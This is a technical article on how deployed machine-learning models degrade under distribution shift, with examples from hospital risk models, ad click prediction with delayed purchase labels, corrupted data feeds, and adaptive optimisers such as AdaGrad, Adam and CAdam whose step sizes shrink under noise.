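One version of the model was trained on the first year of data and never updated. Its AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, a fairly small loss. But its average error in the daily bed forecast rose from 2.7 beds to 10.6, more than a quarter of the roughly 38 children admitted each day. Admission had become more common, and the old model increasingly underestimated how often it happened. A version retrained weekly had an average error of 1.8 beds in 2024.

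Monthly retraining was nearly as accurate as weekly over the whole period, with an average error of 2.7 beds against 2.6, and took a quarter of the computing. Longer gaps were generally worse, though retraining every six months did slightly better than every three, and every two years slightly better than every year. The exact retraining dates probably mattered, since a model retrained just before a change is soon out of date.

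The Perth study also shows why an alarm based only on the inputs can go off when the model still works reasonably well. A classifier could easily tell visits in 2022 to 2024 from those in the first year, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, but the old admission model still ranked children reasonably well on the later visits.

Other models have held up without updates. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on about 370,000 cases from two German hospitals. The models' AUCs did not change significantly from year to year, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic, although the predicted probabilities for sepsis and delirium did shift. The researchers had trained each model on its own hospital's records and removed features that mainly reflected a doctor's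 suspicion, which may have helped. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the models. Sepsis was also rare in their data, so the test could have missed a moderate decline.

Dutta and colleagues also found no decline in version 2 of the Epic model at Mass General Brigham, a New England hospital group. They followed it for less than six months in 2024, when nothing comparable to the first wave of COVID-19 occurred.

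### Recalibrate, retrain or switch off

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities without relearning how it weighs its inputs. A common form adjusts the log-odds:

new log-odds = α + β × old log-odds

Engineers fit α and β to recent patients with known outcomes. Changing α raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk, which is the right correction if the condition has become more or less common but still presents the same way. Changing β makes the predictions more or less extreme. Because recalibration estimates only two numbers, it needs far less data than retraining.

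Recalibration keeps patients in the same order as long as β is positive, so it cannot improve the AUC. If the score is used only to trigger alerts, recalibrating it has the same effect as moving the alert threshold. It could have reduced the number of alerts in April 2020 without making the model any better at distinguishing a COVID-19 fever from a bacterial one.

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed three models of surgical outcomes from 2014 to 2023 and updated them whenever monitoring detected drift in their probabilities. Recalibrating the model for deaths twice and the model for pneumonia four times kept their probabilities steady but did not restore their accuracy. The model for readmissions needed six recalibrations and regained both steady probabilities and accuracy. Recalibration might also have corrected much of the error in the Perth bed forecast, where the ranking had held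 up well, but Williams and colleagues compared only retraining schedules.

A retrained model can learn new relations between inputs and outcomes, but only with enough labelled examples of those relations. Michigan had at most four weeks of COVID-19 patients when it paused its alerts, and many of those patients were probably still in hospital. Alerts can also affect the labels used for retraining. An alert can lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and common definitions of sepsis count those orders as evidence of infection, so the model can help create the labels that seem to confirm its predictions.

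Switching off the alerts needs no labels and takes effect at once, but patients lose the early warnings. How much they lose depends on how good the model was to begin with. At Michigan, version 1 had flagged only 20% of sepsis cases before staff began to act on their own, and just 5% of those early alerts were correct. Pausing it during an emergency was probably the right decision, even if some of the additional alerts were true. The same decision would be harder to justify for version 2. A hospital that pauses its alerts can keep computing the scores in the background and use them to decide when to turn the alerts back on.

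## Click prediction: learning continually from late and unreliable feedback

The Michigan hospital had only a few weeks of COVID-19 patients to learn from when its sepsis alerts surged. Advertising systems show millions of ads a day, and people's clicks label many of them within minutes, so companies often keep training their models while they are in use. But some labels arrive weeks late, and a fault in the data can change a model's parameters before anyone notices it.

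### Why the models update so often

When someone searches for "yarn for sale", a search engine may hold an auction among shops that pay for each click. An ad is worth roughly its bid times the probability of a click. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), a paper on Google's search ads, gives an example in which one shop's ad has a click probability of 15.3% and another's has 10.4%. If the shops bid $1.00 and $1.40, their ads are worth 15.3 cents and 14.6 cents. An error of one percentage point in either probability could change the winner, so the model has to get the probabilities right as well as their order.

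Click probabilities change constantly as campaigns start and end. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana et al., 2019) describes a system at Twitter that released a new model every ten minutes. The paper reports that delaying updates by even five minutes could be very damaging, but gives no figures.

ByteDance updates some parameters even more often. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system that keeps an embedding, a list of learned numbers, for each user and item. Whole models take up several terabytes, too much to copy every minute, so the training servers record which embeddings have changed and send only those to the live servers. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers change in a minute, the update is about 400 megabytes. The network's other weights change more slowly, so the system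 copies them once a day. The live model therefore mixes new and old parameters, but the engineers saw no obvious loss from this.

### Matching a click to its features

Monolith gives each request a unique key so that it can pair each click with the features from the same request. It sends the features to one stream and the user's actions to another. A program called a joiner matches the two by key and writes a training example.

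Someone may buy a product days after seeing it, and the features of every ad shown since then would not fit in memory, so the joiner moves older features to disk. When an action arrives, the joiner looks for the action's key in memory first and then on disk. A purchase on Friday can be paired with the features from Monday's request.

Most ads get no response, so engineers often discard some of the negative examples. Ktena and colleagues kept 5% of them in their offline tests. This multiplies the odds of a click in the data by 20, so a true rate of 1% looks like 17%. Monolith corrects the log-odds when it makes predictions, and in this case would subtract ln 20, or about 3. Google's model instead gives each remaining negative example more weight in training.

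### When a late purchase looks like a refusal

Suppose 100 people click on an ad for running shoes and 10 eventually buy a pair, but only 4 have done so when the learner uses the examples. If it counts the other 96 as negatives, a prediction of 4% gives the lowest training error, so it learns 4% instead of 10%. In general,

rate so far = eventual rate × share of purchases that have arrived

which here is 0.04 = 0.10 × 0.40.

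If every ad had the same delay, the learner would at least rank them correctly. But suppose 5% of people who click on an ad for a phone case buy one, and 90% of those purchases are reported in time. The learner estimates a purchase rate of 4.5% for the phone case and ranks it above the shoes, which sell twice as often.

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, notes that purchases can come up to a month after the ad. A learner would have to wait that long for complete labels, and by then the market would have changed. If it waited only a day, it would still miss the later purchases.

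Chapelle's solution is to train a second model that predicts how long buyers take. Let *p* be the probability that someone eventually buys, and F(e) the share of buyers who have bought by time *e* after the click. The probability of seeing no purchase by then is

1 − pF(e)

Training fits both models to the purchases and non-purchases seen so far. Of the 96 people who have not yet bought shoes, 6 still will, so each has a 6.25% chance of buying. Once 99% of purchases should have arrived, the chance for someone who still hasn't bought falls to about 0.1%. A non-purchase is therefore weak evidence at first that someone will never buy, but it becomes strong evidence as time passes.

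The correction depends on an accurate delay model. Chapelle's method assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, but Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, point out that delays vary by advertiser, often fit no standard distribution and can change over time. For example, a one-day sale might lead shoe buyers to buy sooner, so that 8 of the 10 purchases arrive in time instead of 4. A model that still expects 40% to have arrived would then estimate an eventual purchase rate of 20%, twice the true rate.

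### Learning first and correcting later

Twitter's system immediately used every ad as a negative example, then added a positive example if a click arrived. The table applies this method to the shoe purchases.

| Training examples from 100 clicks on the shoe ad | Negative | Positive | Rate learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per click, using purchases so far | 96 | 4 | 4.0% |
| Immediate negatives, plus purchases so far | 100 | 4 | 3.8% |
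| Immediate negatives, plus all purchases | 100 | 10 | 9.1% |

In the last row, each buyer appears twice, once as a false negative and once as a positive. If the true rate is *p*, the observed rate is b = p / (1 + p). Ktena and colleagues recover the true rate as b / (1 − b), which turns 9.1% back into 10%.

They also tested reweighting the examples. If the model's current prediction is *f*, each positive is weighted by 1 + f and each negative by (1 − f)(1 + f). At *f* = 0.10, the ten positives have a total weight of 11 and the hundred negatives have 99, so the weighted rate is 10% and the prediction stays there. If *f* is too low, the weighted rate is higher than *f*, so training raises *f*.

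Neither method can add purchases that haven't happened yet. Applying the first correction to the middle row of the table gives 4%, not 10%. In a long-running campaign, late purchases from older clicks make up for those still missing from new clicks. A new campaign has no older clicks, so its estimates start too low.

Even so, in a week-long live test, revenue per thousand requests was 55% higher with reweighting and 54% higher with the calculation than with no correction, and the click rate was about 23% higher with either. The test ignored advertisers' budgets, so the gains in normal use might have been different. A third correction, which partly reversed the earlier negative update whenever a click arrived, had performed as well as the others offline but diverged within two days in live use.

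### Newer corrections

*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) combines fast updates with a delay model at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. In the main tests, the learner uses each click once, an hour after it happens. It predicts the chance of a purchase within that hour by multiplying the eventual purchase rate by the share of purchases expected within an hour. Later purchases train only the delay model.

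Learning the delays from newly arrived purchases creates another bias. Suppose half of all buyers take one day and half take two, and an ad's clicks double from 100 one day to 200 the next. Two thirds of the purchases arriving on the third day will have a one-day delay, only because more people clicked on the second day. TWICE corrects for this by comparing each delay with the number of purchases it predicted from clicks at each earlier time.

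The researchers compared TWICE with ten other corrections on public data from Criteo, an advertising company, using purchases within 30 days as the final label. A learner that treated missing purchases as negatives had an AUC of 0.8353. A learner that received every final label immediately, which is impossible in practice, had an AUC of 0.8426. Chapelle's method closed 17.5% of this gap, the best of the other methods closed 57.2%, and TWICE closed 81.8%.

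In an eight-day live test on 10% of traffic, TWICE raised revenue by 1.9% and purchases and other target actions by 2.1%. This is far less than Twitter's gain, but Kuaishou's existing model already corrected for delays. The ratio of predicted to actual purchases moved closer to 1, from 0.961 to 0.990. All the researchers work for Kuaishou, which now uses TWICE for all its traffic in the Kwai app. Each update takes 29 minutes, mostly to prepare the data, so the model updates hourly.

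Other recent work deals with labels that can change more than once. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) accounts for refunds, which can turn a positive label back into a negative one. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) predicts how much people will spend, so each further purchase changes the label. According to an overview in *DMRL* (2026), some methods also learn from what people do soon after a click, which could include putting shoes in a basket. These signals arrive sooner than purchases but are useful only while they still predict purchases.

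### How much do faster updates help?

Liu and colleagues used seven days of Criteo click data to test the value of frequent updates. They trained a model on the first five days and then simulated online learning over the last two. At each interval, the learner made predictions on new data, trained on that data and passed its parameters to the live model. The batch model received no updates during those two days.

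| Update interval | Online AUC (%) | Batch AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Updating every five hours gained 0.24 points over not updating. Shortening the interval to one hour gained another 0.12, but shortening it to 30 minutes added only 0.02 more. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but these results suggest rapidly diminishing returns. The simulation also supplied each interval's complete labels immediately, so it left out the main disadvantage of learning from very recent data, which is that some labels haven't arrived yet.

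Online learning did much better in the live test, improving AUC on one of ByteDance's advertising models by 14.0% to 18.1% on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues do not report the AUCs themselves or how often they retrained the batch model. If that model was very out of date, retraining it more often might have achieved much of the same gain.

Microsoft found that its model for Bing search ads became outdated much more slowly. In *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction*, Iyer, Acharya and colleagues (2018) compared copies of an online learner that had stopped learning at different times. A copy that had stopped more than two months earlier kept most of its advantage over a fixed model. One possible reason is that Bing's inputs included past click rates, which, if kept current, could give the model new information even when its parameters were old. Monolith can't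 rely on such inputs for a new video, because it has to learn the video's embedding from scratch.

### Losing a server

Monolith spreads its parameters across many servers and saves a snapshot of them once a day. If a server fails, engineers restore its latest snapshot, which lacks any updates made since. ByteDance had expected to need snapshots more often, but saw almost no loss of quality with daily ones.

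Liu and colleagues explain this with a calculation. Suppose there are 1,000 servers and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. Then

1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 failures a day

or one failure every ten days. With 15 million daily users spread evenly, each server holds the parameters for 15,000 of them. The system therefore loses up to one day's learning about 0.1% of its users every ten days.

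The assumed failure rate is very low, at about one failure per server every 27 years, but the loss still seems tolerable at a much higher rate. If every server failed once a year, there would be nearly three failures a day. Each would lose, on average, half a day of that server's updates, so the system would lose about 0.14% of its updates overall.

Independence matters much more. If servers fail independently, two or more will fail on the same day only about once every seven months, and ten practically never will. But a faulty software release could stop all 1,000 at once. If that happened once in 27 years and nothing else caused failures, each server would still have the failure rate that Liu and colleagues assume, but that one failure could erase a day's learning about everyone.

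Such failures are common enough to plan for. McGlohon's slides on Google's outages list badly tested releases, overload and unexpected interactions between systems among the usual causes. Any of these can affect many machines at once, as Cloudflare's feature file did.

Liu and colleagues write that a model from the previous day works "embarrassingly well", but their calculation is for a model in which only one part in a thousand is out of date. If a whole model could lose a day's learning without harm, there would be little reason to update it every minute. ByteDance's experience with daily snapshots is also weak evidence about large failures, because the interval between snapshots makes no difference until a server fails.

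The calculation also counts users but leaves out the items they see. A lost server may hold the embeddings of new ads or videos that people across the service are watching, and the model would have to relearn from scratch the embeddings of any that first appeared after the snapshot. Monolith stores its training examples for batch training, so engineers could in principle replay the missing day. This would take computing time, but it would make a simultaneous failure much less serious.

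### Is an online learner safer than retraining?

Unlike a server failure, which removes good updates, a faulty data source adds bad ones. Iyer and colleagues argue that online learning copes better with bad data than full retraining does. They compared a Bing model that made small updates from each new day's data (about two million examples) with one retrained from scratch daily on the previous week's data. The online learner performed better on several days. The retrained model also had two large drops in accuracy, which the researchers attribute to changes in the data.

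The online learner was steadier because each update was small. It made ten passes over each day's data with a step size of 0.00001. With a step size of 0.001 or more its parameters diverged, and with 0.0000001 it learned too slowly. (Google's search-ads model uses AdaGrad, which sets a separate step size for each parameter.) Iyer and colleagues show that their method is closely related to minimising

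new day's loss + (λ/2) × (distance from yesterday's parameters)²

where a larger λ keeps the parameters closer to their previous values. The two methods give similar results when λ equals 1 divided by the step size times the number of passes, as long as the gradients change little between passes.

Small updates protect best against short faults. Suppose an online learner moves a tenth of the way each day towards the model that the day's data alone would produce. One day of corrupted data then has a 10% influence on the learner, falling to about 5% after a week and 1% after three weeks. In a model retrained on the past week, the corrupted day makes up 14% of the data for seven days and then disappears. The online learner is affected less at first but takes longer to recover completely. If the fault lasts a week, the bad data have a 52% influence on the online learner and a 100% influence on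 the retrained model. After a month of bad data, the two are affected almost equally.

Iyer and colleagues did not test any of this by deliberately corrupting the data. Their comparison also gave the online learner an advantage, because it had learned from more than a week of data by the time of most tests. A model retrained on several months of data might have been just as steady. The study is good evidence that a longer memory helps when the data change briefly, but it doesn't show that online learning is safer in general.

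### How a live learner absorbs a bad feed

An online learner in a recommendation system also influences its own training data. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy et al., 2024) describes how this can spread a fault at Meta. If a corrupted feature makes the model overestimate interest in some ads, the system shows those ads more often and people seldom click on them. The next round of training then includes examples from ads the system would never have shown without the fault, so the bad feature also changes the labels and the mix of ads in the training data.

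One of the paper's tests is based on a real incident. Two features came from another model as long lists of numbers, stored in a compressed code. When the code was corrupted, the numbers in the decoded lists became about 30,000 times as large and average predictions fell by 8.81%. This figure covers only the immediate effect, because the researchers used a saved model that had not trained on the corrupted data. Both features had very little influence on the model before the fault, so engineers who monitored only the most important inputs could have missed it. Meta's engineers then added a step that rescales such values before the model combines them with other features.

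*Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes a model that did adapt to a damaged feature. In October 2019, Google engineer Claudiu Gruia received an alert about a model that recommended content to billions of people. One feature had suddenly lost much of its influence, and accuracy had fallen sharply. An infrastructure migration had left many values missing from the feature, which another team supplied. Gruia quickly retrained the model, after which two other features gained influence and accuracy returned to its earlier level.

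This was a good repair, but a continually trained model can make the same adjustment without anyone deciding to make it. After that, its accuracy no longer shows that the feature is broken. When the feature returns, the model will give it little weight until further training raises that weight.

A fault in the labels may be worse. If half the reports of shoe purchases go missing, only 2 of the first 100 clicks will have a recorded purchase when the learner uses them. A delay model that assumes 40% of purchases have been reported by then will estimate an eventual purchase rate of 5%, because a lost report looks the same as no purchase. The system will then show the ad less often, so there will be fewer new purchases to correct the estimate once reporting resumes.

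### Checks and recovery

Google's search-ads model trains on examples in the order they arrive, and engineers score its prediction for each example before the model trains on it. Anil and colleagues value this method, called progressive validation, because it uses all the data for training and immediately measures accuracy on new cases. But it relies on the same labels as training, so if purchase reports are missing, a model that has learned to predict fewer purchases will get a better score.

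Engineers therefore need to check the data as well as the model. At Bing, engineers compared each day's click rates and data volumes with the previous day's. They also compared the online learner with a fixed model and a retrained one, and could return to an earlier snapshot. Meta's learners update too quickly for people to review each new version. According to Meta (2024), an automatic system tests every new snapshot on separate data before it is used for live traffic, and has reduced snapshot corruption by 74% in two years. Other systems block abnormal features and stop models from learning from suspect labels. Meta doesn't define corruption or report how often the checks reject a good model.

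Blocking a bad snapshot protects users, but the learner that produced it still has the damaged parameters. To repair it, engineers have to restore a snapshot from before the fault began and replay the good examples since then. They need to keep several snapshots, because yesterday's is no use if the fault began two days before anyone noticed. The replay will not exactly reproduce the model they would otherwise have had. Anil and colleagues found that when two copies of a deep model were trained on the same data, their individual predictions could differ by as much as 20%, though a smoother activation function brought this below 10%.

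Late labels make it harder to remove the bad examples. If features were corrupted on Tuesday, the joiner may still retrieve them from disk when a purchase arrives two weeks later and create a new training example. Engineers must therefore exclude examples based on when the original request was made, and keep doing so until the last purchases resulting from Tuesday's requests have arrived.

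## How sustained noise shrinks an online learner's steps

A bad data feed can slow an online learner long after the feed recovers. The simplest learner to study tracks a single number.

Suppose a sensor reports the temperature of a tank once a minute. Between readings, the true temperature changes by a random amount with an average of zero and a variance of q. The sensor adds random noise with a variance of r. After each reading, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

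new estimate = old estimate + s × (reading − old estimate)

This is the usual gradient update for half the squared error, with step size s. If s is 1, the learner copies the latest reading, noise included. If s is tiny, it averages over many readings, including some from when the tank was warmer or colder.

### The best step size and the noise floor

Let V be the variance of the error in the estimate. Each update keeps a fraction 1 − s of the old error and adds s times the sensor's noise, and the temperature then moves. These three contributions are independent, so their variances add:

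new V = (1 − s)²V + s²r + q

V settles at the value where new V equals V, which is

V = (q/s + sr) / (2 − s)

or, for small s, about q/(2s) + sr/2. The first term is the error from lagging behind the temperature, and the second is the error from following the noise. *A Novel Family of Adaptive Filtering Algorithms Based on The Logarithmic Cost* (2013) gives an error of the same form for a filter that tracks many numbers at once.

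The total V is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at step size s = √(q/r). This minimum, V = √(qr), is the noise floor.

If q = 0.01 and r = 1, the best step and the floor are both 0.1. If the sensor deteriorates and r rises to 100, the best step falls to 0.01 and the floor rises to 1.

| Step size | Error variance with a good sensor (r = 1) | Error variance with a noisy sensor (r = 100) |
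|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 5.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Small steps are therefore the right response while the noise lasts. But once the sensor recovers, a step of 0.01 leaves the variance about five times as high as it needs to be.

An engineer can easily miss this, because they see the readings and not the true temperature. The average squared gap between the estimate and the next reading is V + r. With the small step, this falls from 101 to about 1.5 when the sensor recovers, which looks like a complete recovery. The engineer would notice the remaining problem only if they knew that 1.1 was possible.

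The square root in the formula for the best step assumes that the temperature wanders at random. If it instead rises by a fixed amount δ every minute, the estimate lags by δ/s, and as s shrinks the squared lag grows much faster than the error from random wandering. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, derive error bounds for gradient descent that allow for steady movement. With such movement, the best step is inversely proportional to the cube root of the noise variance r, so a hundredfold rise in r cuts the step by a factor of 4.6 instead of 10.

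They also study momentum, a popular way to reduce noise by carrying over part of each previous update, and prove that a learner with a lot of momentum must lag behind a moving target for some time, however carefully engineers tune it. It lags because the old updates point to where the target used to be.

### A step that cannot grow back

Engineers seldom know q and r, so they often let the learner set its own step size from the gradients it meets. AdaGrad does this separately for each weight. Google's 2013 model for predicting ad clicks used nearly the same rule, which McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, give as

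step size = a / (b + √(sum of squared gradients so far))

Here a sets the overall scale and b stops the first steps from being too large. McMahan and colleagues explain the idea with ten coins, flipped one at a time. A coin that has been flipped three times needs much larger corrections than one that has been flipped thousands of times. With a single shared step, the rare coin's step would shrink even when it wasn't being flipped. In a test on Google's data, separate steps reduced 1 − AUC by 11.2%. Google considered a 1% reduction large.

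AdaGrad also scales its step correctly with noise. In the tank example, the gradients have a variance of about r, so after t readings the step is about a/√(rt). Like the best step, √(q/r), it is proportional to 1/√r. But AdaGrad's step also shrinks with time, which is right only if the target eventually stops moving. After about a²/q readings, it falls below the best step and keeps shrinking.

The step size can never rise, because the sum of squared gradients only grows. McMahan and colleagues call the rule near-optimal in the sense that its guaranteed bound on total excess loss is within a factor of √2 of the best such bound for any schedule that never increases. After a noisy period ends, the right schedule does increase, so the guarantee does not cover that case.

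Suppose a is 0.1, b is negligible, and a weight has received 10,000 gradients of size 0.1. The sum of squares is 100, its root is 10, and the step size is 0.01. If the data distribution then shifts and the weight has to move by 1, each gradient of 0.1 in the right direction moves it by 0.001, so it needs about 1,000 updates.

Suppose that, before the change, a broken feed supplies another 10,000 gradients of size 1. These add as much to the sum as a million ordinary gradients would, raising it to 10,100 and reducing the step to about 0.001. Moving the weight by 1 now takes about 10,000 updates, even though the feed is working again. Another 10,000 ordinary gradients would have raised the number of updates to only about 1,400.

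A few extreme values can do more damage than a long spell of moderate noise. The corrupted code at Meta, for example, made some values about 30,000 times as large. In a logistic model, the gradient is the prediction error times the feature's value, so a feature that usually produced gradients of 0.1 could produce one of 3,000. That single gradient would add 9 million to the sum, and moving the weight by 1 would then take about 300,000 updates. (Meta's model was more complicated, so this is only an illustration.)

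The small step helps during the fault by limiting how far the bad gradients can push the weight, but it stays small after the fault ends, when that protection is no longer needed. *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers* (2025) similarly warns that AdaGrad may keep taking small steps for weights that once received many large gradients.

### When AdaGrad failed on Wikipedia

The best-documented failure of this kind came from large early gradients. *Why ADAGRAD Fails for Online Topic Modeling* (Lu, Lund and Boyd-Graber, 2017) examines topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. At the start of training, no topic favours any word, and the learner has to discover which words belong together. The gradients during this stage are roughly proportional to the number of documents, so in a large collection they shrink AdaGrad's steps almost to nothing before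 the topics have formed.

The researchers tested this on artificial collections of 300 to a million documents. AdaGrad did well only on the small collections, while Adam, Adadelta and a constant step size also worked on larger ones. Results on real text were similar. AdaGrad was competitive on 1,084 text messages, but on a million Wikipedia articles it failed to find good topics and predicted held-out text worse than the other three methods. The researchers had tuned each method separately, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the difference.

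This is good evidence that large gradients can leave AdaGrad with steps too small to be useful, but weaker evidence about broken feeds, because the data never changed and nothing was faulty. A model that had learned its topics before the large gradients arrived would keep what it had learned and only be slow to change.

The Wikipedia run was also fairly short, at 10,000 updates of 100 articles each. In theory, AdaGrad's steps never reach zero, and the weight in the example above does reach its target after 10,000 updates. Whether a slow learner counts as stalled depends on how soon the data changes again.

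### Letting old gradients fade

One remedy is to shrink the sum of squared gradients over time. DeepRec, a software library for very large recommendation models, offers a version of AdaGrad that does this. According to DeepRec's *AdagradDecay Optimizer*, some models train continuously for more than a month on over a billion examples, after which new data can hardly affect them.

DeepRec shrinks the sum only at fixed intervals, such as four times a day, and never below its starting value. Its developers argue against shrinking it slightly at every update. A billion examples a day in batches of 1,000 make a million updates. If each update multiplied the sum by 0.9999, the morning's first batch would have a weight of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, effectively zero, by midnight. The developers see no reason to treat the morning's examples so differently from the evening's.

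That minimum is important for rare features because the schedule shrinks every weight's sum as time passes, whether or not its feature has appeared. Without a minimum, the sum for a feature that hadn't appeared for months could fall almost to zero, and the next example with that feature would change its weight by a large amount.

Adam, the default method for training most neural networks, does fade its gradients at every update. It keeps a moving average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares, and moves each weight by

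α × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Typically α is 0.001, and each new squared gradient makes up 0.1% of v. With ordinary gradients of 0.1, a weight again moves by 0.001 per update and takes 1,000 updates to move by 1. Immediately after the broken feed, v is about 1 instead of 0.01, so the weight at first moves at a tenth of its normal speed. But v soon falls, and the whole move takes about 3,700 updates, compared with about 10,000 for AdaGrad.

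Fading old readings makes an estimate less accurate when the data are stable. Suppose the tank's temperature is fixed and r is 1. After 10,000 readings, a plain average has an error variance of 0.0001. A learner with a constant step of 0.01 has a variance of 0.005, which is 50 times as large, and more readings will not reduce it. Adam has a similar problem unless engineers gradually lower α, because dividing by √v keeps the updates large even when the gradients have become small.

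*Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) compares Adam with plain gradient descent when the target moves. Its error bound for Adam has separate terms for the moving average of the gradients and the moving average of their squares. Averaging the gradients over a longer period reduces noise but keeps outdated gradients for longer. Averaging their squares over a longer period makes the step size steadier but slower to adjust. In four kinds of simulation, plain gradient descent did better when the target moved quickly and the noise was low, and Adam did better when the target moved slowly and the noise was high.

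The simulations are more convincing than the bounds, because two upper bounds can't show which method has the smaller error. The bound for Adam also applies only if α is below a limit proportional to ε², and parts of the bound grow as ε shrinks. With an ε of 10⁻⁸, a common choice, that limit would usually be far below any α that engineers use. The theory does offer a reason why a larger ε can make Adam more stable when its task changes, as other researchers had observed.

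Engineers who know when a fault began can reset the accumulated squares to the values saved in a snapshot taken before it, which restores the old step size at once. This works only if the snapshot includes the optimiser's state as well as the model's weights.

### Raising the step when the target moves

Fading treats all old gradients alike, whether or not anything has changed. A better method would shorten its memory only when the target moves. Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift*, work out what such a schedule should look like. For linear regression with d weights, batches of B examples and noise variance σ², their step size is

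VB / [(d + 1)V + σ²d]

up to a fixed maximum, where V is now the expected squared distance between the model's weights and the best current ones. When the best weights jump, V rises and so does the step. If they then stay put, V shrinks and the step eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, so there is little cost in stable periods.

In one illustration, researchers tried four constant step sizes, from 0.003 to 0.1, on a problem where the best weights jumped every 100 updates. The largest step size produced by far the most erratic path, but it had the lowest total loss because the learner caught up fastest after each jump.

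Calculating V requires knowing how far the best weights have moved, which a live learner can't observe. Fahrbach and colleagues suggest estimating it from how far the model's own weights have recently moved. This could fail in both situations that matter most here. If the tank's temperature jumps by 10 degrees when the step is 0.01, the learner's temperature estimate moves by only 0.1 degrees, so the jump looks a hundred times too small and the step may stay low. If the temperature is constant but the noise has a variance of 100, a step of 0.1 moves the estimate by about 1 degree every minute. The noise then looks like real temperature change, so the step stays high when it should fall.

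*Fed-ADE* (2026) takes a similar approach for models that adapt on many separate devices, adjusting the step size according to a measured signal of shift. It keeps the step between a fixed minimum and maximum. The minimum is a crude safeguard, but it prevents the step from shrinking to zero.

Another option is to choose how much history to use. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for estimating the latest value of a drifting quantity from noisy observations. Averaging over a short window of recent readings leaves more noise in the estimate, while a long window includes readings that are out of date. The method breaks the sequence into changes at different time scales, discards those small enough to be noise, and rebuilds the latest value from the rest. Its guaranteed error is within a logarithmic factor of the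 error from the best window chosen in advance.

The method doesn't need an estimate of the drift, but its threshold for discarding changes depends on the noise level. If a sensor's noise increased tenfold and nobody adjusted the threshold, the method would treat much of the noise as real movement.

### Holding back updates that disagree

CAdam (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a variant of Adam developed at Tencent and Tsinghua University, uses the direction of the gradients to distinguish noise from distribution shift. For each weight, it checks whether the latest gradient has the same sign as m, the moving average of the gradients. If the signs match, it makes the usual Adam update. If they differ, it leaves the weight unchanged for that step but still updates both of Adam's moving averages.

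Suppose a weight's gradients have been 1 for a long time and suddenly become −1. With Adam's usual settings, m stays positive for six more updates, so Adam keeps moving the weight the wrong way. CAdam holds the weight still for those six updates and moves it in the new direction on the seventh. If only one gradient has the wrong sign, CAdam skips one update and then resumes updating.

The rule blocks only some of the noisy updates. If the gradients are pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution, the latest one still has the same sign as m about 64% of the time, partly because m includes it. CAdam would therefore skip only about a third of the updates.

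Wang and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They either rotated the images during training or replaced 40% of the labels with random ones. They also added the rule to gradient descent with momentum and to AMSGrad, a version of Adam that divides by the largest v so far instead of the current one.

| Method | Sudden 80° rotations: accuracy without → with the rule | Continuous rotation: without → with | 40% random labels: without → with |
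|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 74.83% → 75.99% | 67.19% → 69.08% | 76.38% → 77.61% |
| Adam | 75.07% → 76.05% | 64.61% → 69.13% | 73.86% → 77.20% |
| AMSGrad | 75.00% → 75.78% | 61.22% → 66.35% | 74.28% → 77.20% |

The rule helped in every case, most of all under continuous rotation. AMSGrad did worst there, as one might expect of a method whose steps cannot grow back after a large gradient shrinks them. After the broken feed in the earlier example, AMSGrad would need 10,000 updates to move a weight by 1, no matter how long ago the fault ended.

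These results also complicate the comparison in *Adapt or Forget*. With 40% random labels, gradient descent with momentum beat Adam by 2.5 points, although the noise was high and the images did not rotate. Random labels differ from the noise in the simulations, and momentum may have helped, but noisy data alone are not a good reason to choose Adam.

On the Criteo advertising data, CAdam helped mainly when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, its average AUC across five models was 80.94%, compared with 80.92% for Adam. When the researchers turned 1% of the negative labels into positives, AUC fell by 0.39 points with Adam and 0.12 points with CAdam.

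Tencent also ran 48-hour live tests in seven parts of its recommendation system, on models with 8.3 billion to 330 billion parameters. CAdam improved a grouped version of AUC in all seven, by 0.10 to 0.49 points. The paper gives the average gain as 0.30, but the seven figures average 0.26. When the paper was written, Tencent had been using CAdam in 16 such settings for more than nine months. The consistent gains are encouraging, but the tests were too short to show how well the method works during a long fault.

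CAdam's rule for skipping updates protects their direction but not their size. CAdam still adds every squared gradient to v, including those from updates it skips, so after a burst of large gradients its steps are as small as Adam's.

CAdam could also underestimate rare events. Suppose one ad in 100 gets a click and the model learns from one example at a time. A click produces one large gradient, and Adam spreads its effect over the next few dozen updates. The examples that follow are mostly non-clicks, whose small gradients point the other way, so CAdam skips most of those updates and loses much of the click's effect. The model would settle on a probability well below 1%. Large batches reduce this problem because each mixes clicks and non-clicks. AUC could not reveal the underestimate because it measures only ranking, but an ad auction needs accurate probabilities.

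### Starting afresh without detecting the change

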